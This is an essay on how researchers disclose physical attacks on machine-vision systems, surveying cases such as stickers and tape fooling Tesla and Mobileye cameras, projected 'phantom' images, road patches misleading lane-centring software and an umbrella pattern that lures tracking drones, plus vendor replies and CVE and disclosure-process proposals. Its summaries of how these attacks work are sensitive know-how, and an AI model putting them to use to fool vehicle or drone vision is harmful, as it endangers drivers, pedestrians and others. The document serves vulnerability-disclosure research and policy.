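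None of these cases shows a criminal following a particular researcher's published instructions. That isn't strong evidence that it never happens, because police reports seldom record where a method came from.

The best-documented case of mass copying involved no researchers. On 25 July 2025 the UK began enforcing age checks for pornography and some other online material, and several services offered visitors a face scan that estimated their age. Within about a day, people on social media were telling each other that the scan used by the chat service Discord accepted a picture of a video game character. Journalists tried it, and it worked.

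Opponents of publishing cheap attacks worry about cases like this. The method cost almost nothing, a huge number of people wanted to use it, and few of them feared punishment. But researchers couldn't have prevented it by staying silent, because players found the trick themselves as soon as they had a reason to look. Many people could also get around the checks more easily with software that made them appear to be in another country. Proton, which sells such software, said that its hourly sign-ups had risen by more than 1,400%.

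### Do attackers use the methods that academics publish?

Much academic work on fooling machine-learning systems relies on gradients, calculations that show how to change each part of an input to move the model's score the most. In 2023 Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and industry argued that "real attackers don't compute gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese's team could not identify a real attacker who had built an attack that way; actual attackers used simpler tricks.

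Musser and colleagues were slightly more cautious the same year. They concluded that attacks on AI systems had mostly taken place in research settings, with some evidence of real hackers exploiting them. The workshop's participants expected such attacks to become more common wherever beating a model brought a clear financial or strategic benefit, which fits the fraud against tax systems and banks.

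Published counts of "real-world" attacks need to be interpreted carefully. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases mainly from ATLAS, a catalogue kept by the American research organisation MITRE. In some cases, academics had attacked a product in use without malice, and it was unclear who would want to carry out the same attack maliciously. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) counted 26 attack scenarios in ATLAS from 2016 to 2024, and found 254 attacks in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports. The figure of 254 came from an automated search for words such as "attack", so it may include cases in which someone used AI to attack people.

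There is little newer evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no concrete case of an intruder using gradients to evade detection. That claim concerns systems that monitor computer networks, where outsiders can't easily examine the model or test their attacks on it, whereas someone who wants to fool a phone or a car can buy one and test attacks on it.

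If attackers prefer simple tricks, publishing a complicated method does little immediate harm, and simple attacks deserve more thought before publication. But a complicated method can become easy to use once somebody turns it into a file that others can print. A finder can publish a paper on how to calculate an adversarial pattern and withhold the finished pattern, which anyone with a printer could use. The paper alone is useful mainly to people with the skill to repeat the work.

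## How have attacks on car vision been disclosed, and how did the makers respond?

Several research teams have bought, borrowed or rented cars, fooled their cameras and told the makers what they found. The cases from 2019 to 2021 show how companies handled reports of problems they couldn't easily fix with a software update, though the results are too old to show how a car on sale today would perform.

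### Tesla Autopilot, 2019

Keen Security Lab, a research team at the Chinese internet company Tencent, had been reporting flaws to Tesla for years. Its *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, posted on 29 March 2019, describes three attacks on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In one, the lab took over the computer that runs Autopilot and steered the car with a wireless gamepad.

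The other two attacks fooled the cameras. An image shown in front of the windscreen turned on the wipers, which Tesla controls with a camera and a neural network instead of the usual rain sensor. Stickers on the road made the car steer into the oncoming lane. The test car was a Model S 75 running software version 2018.6.1. Neither camera attack required breaking into the car's software, according to the full paper from Tencent Keen Security Lab.

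Tesla replied to each result separately, and the lab published the replies. Tesla said that it had fixed the main flaw behind the gamepad attack in a 2017 update and released another security update in 2018, both before the lab reported this research. It didn't promise any changes in response to the wiper and lane-sticker attacks. It said that a driver can switch the wipers to manual and can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes.

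Tesla explained the difference in an emailed statement quoted in Packet Storm's *Researchers Trick Tesla Autopilot Into Steering Into Oncoming Traffic*. It said the remaining findings all depended on somebody having "artificially altered" the car's surroundings, which it didn't consider a realistic concern.

Tesla praised the lab's work but wasn't going to act on it. It told the lab that the report didn't qualify for a bug bounty but had taken an "extraordinary amount of time, effort, and skill", according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*. Elon Musk wrote "Solid work by Keen, as usual", the South China Morning Post reported. Enrique Dans, a professor at IE Business School, sided with Tesla in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*. He didn't think the lane result was a bug, but thought it might merit some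 action from Tesla.

It is unknown when the lab told Tesla about the camera attacks. Its paper of nearly 40 pages explains the fixed flaw and the unfixed ones in similar technical detail. Tesla saw no need to fix the lane-sticker attack, so a longer embargo would probably have achieved little. Project Zero would also have published once Tesla decided that no fix was needed.

### Tape on a speed limit sign, 2020

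The security company McAfee spent 18 months studying attacks on traffic sign recognition. It tested a 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X, which used a camera system from the supplier Mobileye. The researchers began with carefully designed stickers and ended with a short strip of black tape, which made the camera read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph.

One of the cars then began to accelerate towards 85 under cruise control, and the driver braked. McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) adds that this seemed to happen only when the driver first switched on cruise control with a double tap of the lever.

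McAfee reported its altered-sign attack to Tesla on 27 September 2019 and to Mobileye on 3 October. Its policy was to give vendors 90 days before publishing, but it waited until 19 February 2020, 145 days after telling Tesla and 139 days after telling Mobileye. It released photographs, a video and a record of its test conditions. A picture of the altered sign revealed the whole method, so McAfee couldn't have shown the result while keeping the method private.

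Tesla and Mobileye both thanked McAfee but expressed no plans to change the existing system. According to MIT Technology Review, Tesla said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware. Mobileye was less appreciative in public than McAfee's account suggests it was in private. A spokesperson told the magazine that the altered sign could fool a human too, and that Mobileye does not consider tricking the camera an attack.

 

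Mobileye held that fooling the camera isn't an attack. Its point about human drivers has some merit, but a person who misread the sign would probably still notice that 85 made no sense on that road.

Mobileye also told McAfee that newer versions of the camera handled these cases. McAfee tried the attack on one 2020 vehicle with the latest version and it didn't appear to work, though McAfee called its testing "very limited". The disclosure probably didn't cause this improvement, because Mobileye had almost certainly designed the camera for a 2020 car before the disclosure in October 2019.

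Owners of the older Teslas got no fix. Steve Povolny, who led the McAfee team, told MIT Technology Review that the owners couldn't upgrade to the newer hardware. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016 (Fortune, 2020), so it had little commercial reason to spend money on them. McAfee told Fortune that the problem wasn't a serious risk to motorists, and described the work as "highly academic" in its own post.

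### Projected people and split-second signs, 2020

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, attacked advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) with light, which, unlike tape on a sign, leaves no physical evidence. The team, based mainly at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, tested a Mobileye 630 and Tesla's Model X with two generations of hardware. The Tesla braked for a picture of a pedestrian projected onto the road. It also stopped in the middle of a road when a stop sign appeared for an eighth of a second in a billboard advertisement.

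The team emailed both companies through their bug bounty programmes from early May to October 2019, according to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*. A first paper (Nassi, Nassi and colleagues, 2020) appeared in a public archive on 28 January 2020, nearly nine months after the first emails. A conference paper on the split-second version of the attack appeared later that year. It is unclear whether the 2019 emails covered the billboard attack.

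According to the researchers, Mobileye replied that there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw", because the system had seen an image of a road sign and accepted it. Tesla wouldn't comment on the findings because some of the tests used an experimental stop sign feature, though that reason doesn't apply to the test with the projected pedestrian.

The researchers partly agreed with Mobileye. They wrote that phantoms, their name for these images, "are definitely not bugs" and that no programmer could remove them by adding a line of code. But they blamed a fundamental flaw in models that had not been trained to tell real objects from pictures of them.

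A fix would also involve a difficult trade-off. The team suspected that Tesla's software brakes for anything that looks like an obstacle, even if the radar and ultrasonic sensors detect nothing. This is defensible, because ignoring a real pedestrian is much worse than braking for a fake one. The team proposed a defence that uses four small neural networks to check an object's light, context, surface and depth. In the team's tests, it caught 99.4% of phantoms with no false alarms. There is no public record that either company adopted it.

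### Dirty patches on the road, 2020–2021

Tesla had dismissed the lane stickers partly because the driver could take over. In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), Sato, Shen and colleagues, mainly at the University of California, Irvine, studied an attack that might not leave the driver enough time to do so. The attack used printed patches that looked like dirty road repairs. They tested it on OpenPilot, open-source software that can steer more than 80 car models using a dashboard camera.

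On recordings of real driving, the attack succeeded more than 97.5% of the time and took less than a second on average, while the team assumed that a typical driver needs 2.5 seconds to react. This weakens Tesla's argument, although the result came from different software.

The researchers fed the attack's effect directly into OpenPilot on a Toyota Camry instead of driving the car over the patches, because they had no private track and OpenPilot wouldn't engage below 28 mph. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten trials, and its automatic emergency braking never activated.

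The *Dirty Road Can Attack* team made its basic idea public in March 2020, when it put a conference poster describing an early version of the work online. In early August it began notifying 13 companies that develop lane-centring systems. Ten replied that they had started investigations, and some met the researchers, according to the project's website. The team posted a first version of the full paper that September and presented it at a conference on 13 August 2021, which gave the companies about a year's notice of the talk. It also released code and data.

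Ten of the 13 companies replied, which is a good response, but nobody has published what their investigations found. UC Irvine's *Computer Science Team Presents Research*, a summary of the August 2021 talk, still says only that the ten had replied and started investigating. Most of the 13 had received a warning about a technique but no demonstration on their own product, so promising to investigate was an easy and reasonable reply. They also had no obvious fix, since the team tried five defences that work on the neural network itself and none stopped the attack without making normal driving worse.

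### Four recent cars and 30 tests, 2025

The companies that promised to investigate needed to know whether an attack on research software would work on their own cars. Wang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the lane-centring study, tested this for attacks on traffic-sign recognition. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, from brands popular in the United States, and presented the results in February 2025 at NDSS, a computer security conference.

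The team took three published methods for hiding a sign with stickers and built each one against two public models. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, with one car recognising both, which gave five pairings of car and sign and 30 combinations in all. The team drove past each altered sign three times.

The overall success rate was 6.67% because only two of the combinations worked, but those two worked every time. Both involved stop signs and the same car, which still read the altered speed limit signs correctly.

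Three runs are too few to establish a 100% success rate. Stickers that worked half the time would fool the car on all three runs one time in eight, and would fail on all three just as often. The evidence for the general pattern is stronger, because 28 attacks that each worked half the time would almost never all fail. The team also drove at only 5 mph, for safety. A faster car gives its camera less time to detect the sign, so hiding a sign might be easier on a real road.

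#### Why did so many attacks fail?

Wang and colleagues think the sign memory described earlier is one major reason. To test for it, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, took the sign away and waited for up to a minute. They then drove past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four models still responded as if the sign were there. Remembering signs makes sense for speed limits, which apply only once the car has passed the sign.

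When the researchers could examine the network they were attacking, one method fooled it an average of 56.8% of the time across the range of distances. But a sticker can beat the system's memory only by working every time. After accounting for this, the researchers estimated a 6.6% chance of hiding the sign from the whole system.

Memory can't fully explain the results, though, because the only car without a lasting memory resisted every attack, and the car that was fooled by two of them had one. The networks in commercial cars may differ too much from the public models for most stickers to transfer.

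The low success rate also applies only to hiding signs, whereas memory makes fake signs easier to create. For one method that could do both, the team estimated that it would succeed against unfamiliar research models 12.4% of the time when hiding a sign and 64.2% of the time when making one appear. The team didn't test fake signs on the four cars, so the 6.67% should give makers little reassurance.

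#### Telling the makers and hiding the names

Wang and colleagues told the makers of all four cars about the results, including the makers of the three that had resisted the attack. Under an agreement with the companies, they didn't say which models they had tested. They listed the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson as candidates, one of which they had not tested.

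This gives the maker fairly weak anonymity. The vulnerable car was the only one of the four that recognised both kinds of sign, so somebody who knew the five models well might be able to identify it. The anonymity also leaves the other makers on the list under some suspicion.

Withholding the car's name harms drivers less than withholding the name of a phone that unlocks for a photograph harms its owners. A phone's owner who knows about the flaw can turn off face unlock, but a driver has to watch for stop signs whatever the dashboard shows. The greater harm is to accountability, because outsiders can't check whether the maker has fixed the problem, and the paper doesn't report a fix.

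### Infrared light, maps and drones, 2025–2026

More recent papers often mention notifying companies but say little about the replies. For example, *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (September 2025) reports that the researchers sent their findings and a proposed defence to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and OnSemi. The researchers had tested only open-source models, so each company would have had to check whether its own products were vulnerable.

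*Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes attacks on software that builds a map of the road as the car drives. The researchers tested the attacks with an experimental vehicle on closed roads in an industrial park. They sent details and possible countermeasures to the maintainers of the affected models and to "the relevant companies". They don't name the companies, so outsiders can't ask them what they did in response.

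The best-documented recent case involves drones that use a camera to follow a person. A UC Irvine team led by Shaoyuan Xie printed a pattern on an umbrella that makes the drone's software behave as if the person were moving away. The drone then flies closer to keep its distance, until someone can catch it with a net or knock it down. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes tests on three products, with ten flights each:

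| Drone | Result |
|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | Came within range of a net gun in 60% of flights; never crashed |
| DJI Neo | Crashed in 60% of flights |
| HoverAir X1 | Crashed in 80% of flights |

With only ten flights, a result of six in ten means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine tenths. But even a rate of about a quarter would matter to a police force that relies on such a drone.

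The team told DJI and HoverAir before it made anything public, but when it did so is unknown. It posted the paper in September 2025 and presented it in February 2026. The material it released included a website, datasets and demonstration videos (Bell, 2026, *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones*).

DJI confirmed in March 2026 that it had received the findings, according to *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026), an article on Military.com. It declined to discuss the uses described because its products "are not intended for military purposes". DJI may have focused on military use because a military news site had asked the question. But the researchers were also concerned about police and border drones, and DJI's statement lists public safety among the intended uses of its products. HoverAir has made no known public reply.

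DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, doubted that a simple patch would work. The software could check the camera's picture against other sensors before moving the drone, but the original HoverAir X1 has no obstacle sensors. Makers of phones without depth sensors face a similar limit.

None of these three teams tested a robotaxi in commercial service. That is a pity because a robotaxi company controls its whole fleet and could restrict routes or change the software much faster than thousands of private owners could.

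### What do the replies show?

| Case | System tested | Notice | Published | Reply | Known fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot, 2019 | Tesla Model S 75 | Tesla, date unknown | Detailed paper and video | Software flaw already fixed; camera attacks not a real-world concern | Software flaw only |
| Speed limit signs, 2020 | 2016 Tesla Model S and X with Mobileye cameras | Tesla on 27 September 2019; Mobileye on 3 October 2019 | Photographs, video and test records | Both grateful, with no plan to change the existing system | None for old cameras; newer ones apparently unaffected |
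| Projected images, 2020 | Tesla Model X; Mobileye 630 | Both companies, from early May 2019 | Papers, videos and a defence | Mobileye saw no vulnerability; Tesla declined to comment | None |
| Lane centring, 2020–2021 | OpenPilot | 13 companies, from early August 2020 | Paper, code and data | Ten said they were investigating | None |
| Traffic signs, 2025 | Four cars from 2023 and 2024 | All the makers, date unknown | Results without the cars' names | Companies agreed terms for anonymity | None |
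| Near-infrared light, 2025 | Open-source models | Five named companies, date unknown | Paper and a defence | Unknown | None |
| Map building, 2025 | Experimental vehicle | Model maintainers and unnamed companies, date unknown | Paper, with details promised on a website | Unknown | None |
| Tracking drones, 2025–2026 | Two DJI drones and one HoverAir | Both makers, before publication | Paper, data and videos | DJI confirmed receipt; HoverAir unknown | None |

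Companies responded in six of the eight cases, but the only documented fix was for the software flaw that let Keen Security Lab steer a Tesla with a gamepad. The results were similar in the biometric cases, where the laptops got new drivers but the vein readers got no known fix.

Attacks that aren't purely digital can also get a more formal response. *Physical-Layer Signal Injection Attacks on EV Charging Ports* (2025) describes attacks that send false electrical signals through a car's charging port. The researchers received four official identifiers for their reports, and several vendors said they would investigate or mitigate the problems. A charging port can be made to verify more strictly what it is connected to, but a camera has to take in light from any source.

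The makers may have responded even where no fix is documented. A carmaker can retrain its network and release the new version in a routine update without mentioning the attack. It may also have tested the attack and found that its cars resisted it, as most of the cars in the traffic sign study did. Lawyers may also advise silence, because an American carmaker that decides its cars have a safety defect must tell the regulator within five working days.

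A maker's silence is weak evidence of whether it has fixed the problem. Suppose 30% of makers fix it and the rest do nothing. If 80% of those that fix it say nothing in public, and so do 95% of those that don't, then about 27% of the silent makers have fixed it, which is close to the 30% for all makers.

Repeating the attack on an updated car would reveal much more. McAfee did something close to this when it tried its tape on a 2020 vehicle, and that brief test is the best public evidence in any of these cases that a later product resisted a camera attack. Other researchers could run similar tests on the drones, which anyone can buy. To repeat the traffic sign attack, they would first have to work out which car was used.

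## Do computer-security norms fit physical attacks on AI vision?

Carmakers may have ignored reports about fooled cameras because they didn't take them seriously, or because coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) suits a different kind of problem. A finder who follows CVD assumes that the flaw is discrete, that it belongs to an identifiable product, that others can reproduce it, that a fix exists, and that the maker can deliver the fix. Ordinary software flaws usually meet all five conditions. An attack on machine vision may meet most of them if the finder has fooled a particular product, but few if the finder has fooled only a downloaded model.

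### Is there a discrete flaw?

A vision network has no faulty line of code to correct. Even a good network misses some ordinary signs, so a single miss proves little.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, make this point with a spam filter. Everybody expects occasional mistakes, so a report that one unwanted message got through is almost useless, but a report that describes an easy way to get messages past the filter is worth acting on. By the same reasoning, a sticker that repeatedly hides signs is a much more useful finding than a photograph of one misread sign.

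*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020), written largely from within CERT/CC, suggests treating a model's acceptable error rate as a kind of security policy. An attacker who pushes errors above that rate has broken the policy.

Suppose a car normally misses 1% of stop signs but misses an altered sign on three of ten drives. Chance alone would produce three or more misses in only about one in 9,000 sets of ten drives, so the alteration almost certainly made a difference. Ten drives are too few to tell whether it works closer to 10% or 60% of the time. The finder also needs to know the normal error rate, which may mean driving past the unaltered sign many times.

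Counting the flaws is harder. The CVE catalogue generally counts two flaws separately if a vendor could fix one without fixing the other. But retraining a network to resist one sticker may or may not make it resist another, and nobody can be sure until they have tried it.

How the model is used also matters. Spring and colleagues repeat an argument that buildings had no airplane-related vulnerabilities before people invented airplanes. Similarly, a network that misreads a stickered stop sign can cause a crash in a car but does little harm in an app that sorts holiday photographs.

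### Whose product is it?

People who find an attack on a public model often don't know which company to tell. Wang and colleagues did know, because they had found a specific car that missed altered stop signs on every run.

Spring and colleagues discuss a T-shirt whose printed pattern hid its wearer from two popular object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2. Both detectors were free to download, and YOLOv2 had been available since 2016. Programmers had rewritten Faster R-CNN for several software frameworks, and anyone could retrain a copy. There was no list of products that used either detector, and companies rarely reveal which models they use.

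Shared libraries cause a similar problem in ordinary software, and companies have responded by listing the components in their products. Such lists would also help with models, but less. A product that contains an unmodified copy of a flawed library usually has the flaw, but retraining may have removed a vulnerable model's weakness, or the product's other software may compensate for it, so each maker would still have to test its own product.

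### Can somebody else reproduce it?

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defences for self-driving systems. They also ran stop-sign attacks in a simulator under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. Results for the sign detector alone often contradicted those for the complete driving system. A maker that tests the detector and a finder who tests the car could therefore disagree about the same attack even if neither made a mistake.

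Differences between model versions can also make a fix hard to confirm. Musser and colleagues observe that some companies retrain their models continually and others ship versions tuned to each device. An attack may work on one version and fail on another. If the product doesn't show its owner which version it is running, a finder whose sticker attack fails on a second try can't tell whether the maker fixed the problem or the light was worse.

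These difficulties are manageable when the finder identifies the car and records its software version. The finder can give the maker the printed sticker and report the distance, speed and time of day, and the maker can repeat the test on its own track. This takes more work than running demonstration code, but carmakers already do this kind of work.

Other researchers may have more trouble. Shen and colleagues found a substantial lack of open-source code, particularly in papers from the security community.

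### Does a fix exist, and can the maker deliver it?

No general fix existed when Spring and colleagues wrote in 2020. They knew of no secure way to use gradient descent, which is the usual method of training a neural network and adjusts it step by step to reduce its errors. They wrote that every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defenses.

But a maker may be able to fix a particular attack without solving the general problem. In 2019 Apple addressed a flaw in Face ID that let a 3D model of the owner's face unlock the phone. Apple did this by improving Face ID's machine-learning models, so a physical spoof of a deployed camera system can have a software fix. Apple didn't release details, and it is unclear how well the improved models resist other masks.

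Retraining can also make a system worse. Suppose a carmaker's fleet passes 10 million stop signs a day. Vandals have put stickers on ten signs, each passed by 1,000 of the cars a day, and the cars miss those signs 40% of the time, or 4,000 times a day. If retraining prevents all of those misses but raises the miss rate on ordinary signs from 0.10% to 0.15%, it adds about 5,000 misses a day elsewhere. The carmaker could reasonably decide not to retrain. It might still do so if the vandals had chosen signs at the most dangerous junctions, where a miss would do more harm.

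Some protections may not require changing the network. Against the T-shirt, Spring and colleagues suggest infrared cameras, because a pattern that shows up in heat is much harder to make than a printed one. They also suggest that a site could require uniforms. Both would be practical for a guarded building but not for a public road.

Delivering a fix depends on who controls the device. A robotaxi company can update its whole fleet, but the publisher of a free model can't replace the copies already inside other companies' cameras.

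### Can a misreading get a CVE number?

Numbering authorities, the organisations that assign CVE numbers, decide which flaws qualify. The authority for a product is often its own maker.

In 2020 CERT/CC published a general warning, VU#425163, that attackers can make classifiers trained by gradient descent produce errors of the attacker's choosing, but didn't give it a CVE number. Spring and colleagues checked the rules then in force and concluded that the problem seemed to qualify for one. Even so, several of them and several CERT/CC analysts thought it was a category of weakness, like "buffer overflow", rather than a specific vulnerability. No vendor was responsible for repairing it, because nobody owns gradient descent.

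They also had practical objections. In a trial calculation, they scored the severity at 10.0, the maximum, because the worst case for a technique used everywhere includes crashing a car. A CVE number would also have created a problem for the many organisations that must promptly fix every vulnerability that has one, which would have had no way to fix this one.

Computer-security norms have worked better for flaws in particular products. Cattell and colleagues describe the first CVE number for a problem caused by a machine-learning model, CVE-2019-20634, which concerned Proofpoint's email filter. An attacker who collected enough of the filter's scores could train a copy of its model and use the copy to learn which messages would get through. The remedy was to reveal less information.

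That is a fairly weak precedent for cameras, because the vendor could hide the scores without making the model any harder to fool. Apple's Face ID flaw, CVE-2019-8760, is a closer precedent, because Apple fixed it by changing the models. A flaw in Cylance's malware detector got a warning from CERT/CC but no CVE number, so authorities haven't treated such cases consistently.

The current version of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August 2026. Authorities may not decide whether to assign a CVE number based solely on a product's use of machine learning, and they should assign numbers whether or not a fix exists. Two other rules make it harder for attacks on cameras to qualify. A physical attack generally doesn't qualify unless the product has a security feature, claim or policy meant to stop it. Getting past an "inherently imperfect"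 detection technique generally doesn't qualify either, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or one implementation has a specific flaw.

Neither rule was obviously written to cover road signs. The examples of physical attacks involve things like access to a processor or memory, and "detection" probably refers mainly to products such as malware scanners. The table applies a plausible reading of the rules to five cases.

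| Case | Main consideration | Would it get a number? |
|---|---|---|
| A mask opens a phone whose maker claims that it resists masks | The attack defeats a claimed defence | Probably |
| A photograph opens a phone whose maker promises only convenience | There is no claimed defence | Probably not |
| A sticker hides stop signs from one car model on every run | The car may have a specific flaw, or just imperfect detection | Uncertain |
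| A pattern fools a detector that anyone can download | The detector is a public product, but its detection is imperfect | Uncertain |
| Trained networks in general can be fooled | No particular product has the flaw | Probably not |

An authority that can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign a CVE number. If a flaw is already public and the maker declines to assign a number or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a body higher up in the CVE Program has to decide whether a vulnerability exists. Under today's rules, Mobileye's reply that it saw "no vulnerability" would not settle the matter.

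Little guidance has yet been written specifically for cameras. Minutes from the CVE Board describe a draft AI playbook that focuses on prompt injection (hiding instructions in the text a chatbot reads) and on model files that can cause harm when a program loads them. The group that drafted it thought most problems arise in the applications around a model. NVIDIA takes a similar view in the title of its article *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*.

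A car is an application in this sense, so the view doesn't rule out a number for a car that misses altered signs, but it does count against one for the downloaded detector. A number for the detector could still be useful, because a maker that knew it had used the detector could look up the detector and test its own product. But Spring and colleagues worry that researchers would see such a number as a black mark and stop sharing their models.

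### Apply the norms, adapt them, or presume that every model is vulnerable?

The simplest approach is to apply coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) as it is. McAfee did so when it gave Tesla and Mobileye its usual notice before publishing its attack using an altered speed limit sign. This works reasonably well when the finder has beaten a named product, because even a maker that can't retrain the network can warn drivers, restrict a feature or explain why it disagrees. But CVD gives the finder very little guidance when there is no known product and therefore no vendor to notify.

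Spring and colleagues favour connecting the two fields, so that security teams learn how models fail and machine-learning researchers learn how notice works. Their example is medical devices, where regulators and security specialists gradually built a disclosure process with the manufacturers. Musser and colleagues likewise recommend that researchers and companies experiment with extending existing security processes. They expect companies to rely more on reducing risk and to leave some systems running with known vulnerabilities.

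A more radical position is to presume that every trained vision model is vulnerable until proven otherwise. On this view, privately warning a carmaker about one more attack is redundant, because the company should already have assumed its system was vulnerable. Machine-learning researchers have often behaved as if they accepted this. In 2020, Spring and colleagues called the field's habit "zero notification", meaning that researchers usually published without warning anyone who built or used the system.

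The presumption is sensible for a company designing a product, which should not assume that its camera will read every altered sign correctly, whether or not anyone has published an attack. But it is a poor reason to withhold notice from a company whose product has failed a test. Three of the four recent cars that Wang and colleagues tested resisted every attack, so the maker of the fourth learned something important that it couldn't have inferred from a general presumption.

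General beliefs about these attacks have also changed quickly. Shen and colleagues recall a 2017 paper arguing there was no need to worry about adversarial examples in object detection for self-driving cars. In 2018, two papers demonstrated physical attacks on camera-based detection.

### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Cattell and colleagues propose replacing the universal definition of a vulnerability with one that depends on the vendor's promises. The vendor publishes a "model card" that describes what the system is for, how well it should work and which weaknesses the vendor doesn't plan to fix. A flaw is unexpected behaviour that falls outside this stated intent and scope.

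The process would work like this:

1. The finder submits sample inputs, the system's outputs and an explanation of how they contradict the model card.
2. The vendor checks that the samples really produce those outputs.
3. The vendor accepts the report, asks for more data, or rejects it as out of scope or statistically unsound.
4. If the vendor rejects the report, the finder can appeal to a panel of independent experts, who may look at confidential data that the vendor won't show the finder.
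5. After the vendor accepts a flaw, an automatic test keeps checking whether it has come back in later versions.

This proposal covers cameras in principle, and some of its examples concern image models. One sample card describes an image model as vulnerable to small adversarial changes and unsuitable for sensitive applications. A vendor that advertised protection against such changes would have to accept reports about them.

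For physical attacks, the fifth step is attractive but difficult. A carmaker can automatically run stored pictures of a stickered sign through each new network. This doesn't test the lens, the car's memory of earlier signs or its decision to brake, so a car could pass the test and still have the flaw on the road.

The vendor also writes the card, so a carmaker could declare all altered signs out of scope and reject every report, and the panel would have little basis for overruling it. Buyers would still learn something from a public statement that the maker doesn't expect its sign reader to work on signs with stickers. Mobileye's view that fooling the camera isn't an attack would be much more useful in the product's documentation than in an email to researchers.

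Cattell and colleagues arranged to try the process at a generative AI testing event at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference. A successful trial would show that finders, vendors and a panel can work together, but not that the process can handle physical attacks affected by rain, distance and moving vehicles.

### FLARE-AI

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the more basic problem that finders don't know where to send a report. They compared 12 existing reporting systems. Eight accepted reports about any company's AI, and the other four accepted only reports about the systems of Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms had from seven to 53 fields, and a finder who wanted to tell several organisations had to enter much the same information several times.

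FLARE-AI is a single online form. Its first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which needs separate handling because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are compulsory, and a finder with more to tell can fill in up to 30.

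The form then produces a report that both people and computers can read. The finder can download it and send it privately, or have FLARE-AI deliver it to recipients chosen from dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases. If the finder names a particular model, the system adds its developer to the recipients. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central store of the reports, which would be an obvious target for attackers.

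FLARE-AI covers all kinds of AI flaw, so a finder could use it to report a misread sign. But Longpre and colleagues designed it mainly for general-purpose AI. They consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and CERT/CC, but no carmaker, drone maker or specialist biometrics company. A report naming a free object detector would probably reach its publishers, but not the companies that had built it into cameras. Longpre and colleagues leave the problem of flaws that spread through such supply chains to future work.

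FLARE-AI would save time when a report has many known recipients. For car vision, researchers lack a list of recipients, and a better form can't supply one unless makers reveal which models they use or agree to receive reports about all of them.

### What do conferences require?

Academic researchers need conferences to accept their papers, so conference rules may influence them more than any reporting system. Security conferences have asked authors about notifying vendors for years. The 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy told authors that notifying vendors helps protect users in nearly every case, and treated notice given 45 to 90 days before publication as consistent with authors' ethical obligations. NDSS has asked authors whose papers deal with vulnerabilities to describe the steps they have taken or plan to take to address them, such as telling the vendors. Since 2025, USENIX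 Security has required every paper to discuss ethics.

Machine-learning and vision conferences have given broader guidance. In its code of ethics, NeurIPS tells researchers to consider whether their work could create security vulnerabilities in real use and, if so, to recommend or provide protection. CVPR has encouraged authors to discuss possible harm to society. As of 2025, neither conference had a notice period like the IEEE symposium's.

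The difference affects a large share of the research. Of the 53 papers in the review by Shen and colleagues, 48 described new attacks. The reviewers classified 24 of these as coming from security, 21 from computer vision or machine learning, and three from elsewhere. Two teams that found similar attacks on the same detector could face quite different questions about notice, depending on where they submitted their papers.

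Nobody seems to have published a count of how many papers on adversarial attacks mention notifying anyone. McAfee and the teams led by Sato and Wang did report notifying someone, but they were security researchers studying driving systems that people could buy or install. Their practice is weak evidence about the hundreds of papers on downloaded models. A count would need to separate papers whose authors had nobody to notify from those whose authors didn't try.

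Even the stricter conferences' rules leave a gap. The IEEE rule covered vulnerabilities in deployed systems, but a team that had attacked only a research model could truthfully say it didn't know of any deployed system with the same vulnerability.

### Who should hear about an attack that nobody has tried on a product?

Suppose a university team prints a pattern that hides a parked van from a free object detector in 80 of 100 photographs. The team hasn't tested it on a car and can't find any company that admits to using the detector.

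The team should tell the detector's publisher, who can confirm the result, add a warning to the documentation and perhaps improve the next version. This takes one email. Notifying the publisher doesn't justify a long embargo, because the publisher can't repair copies people have already downloaded.

It is less clear whether the team should also tell carmakers. Published sign attacks have rarely worked on commercial cars, so suppose that one carmaker in 15 is vulnerable to the van pattern. If the team writes to 60 carmakers and each has an engineer investigate for two weeks, they would spend 120 engineer-weeks to find about four vulnerable products.

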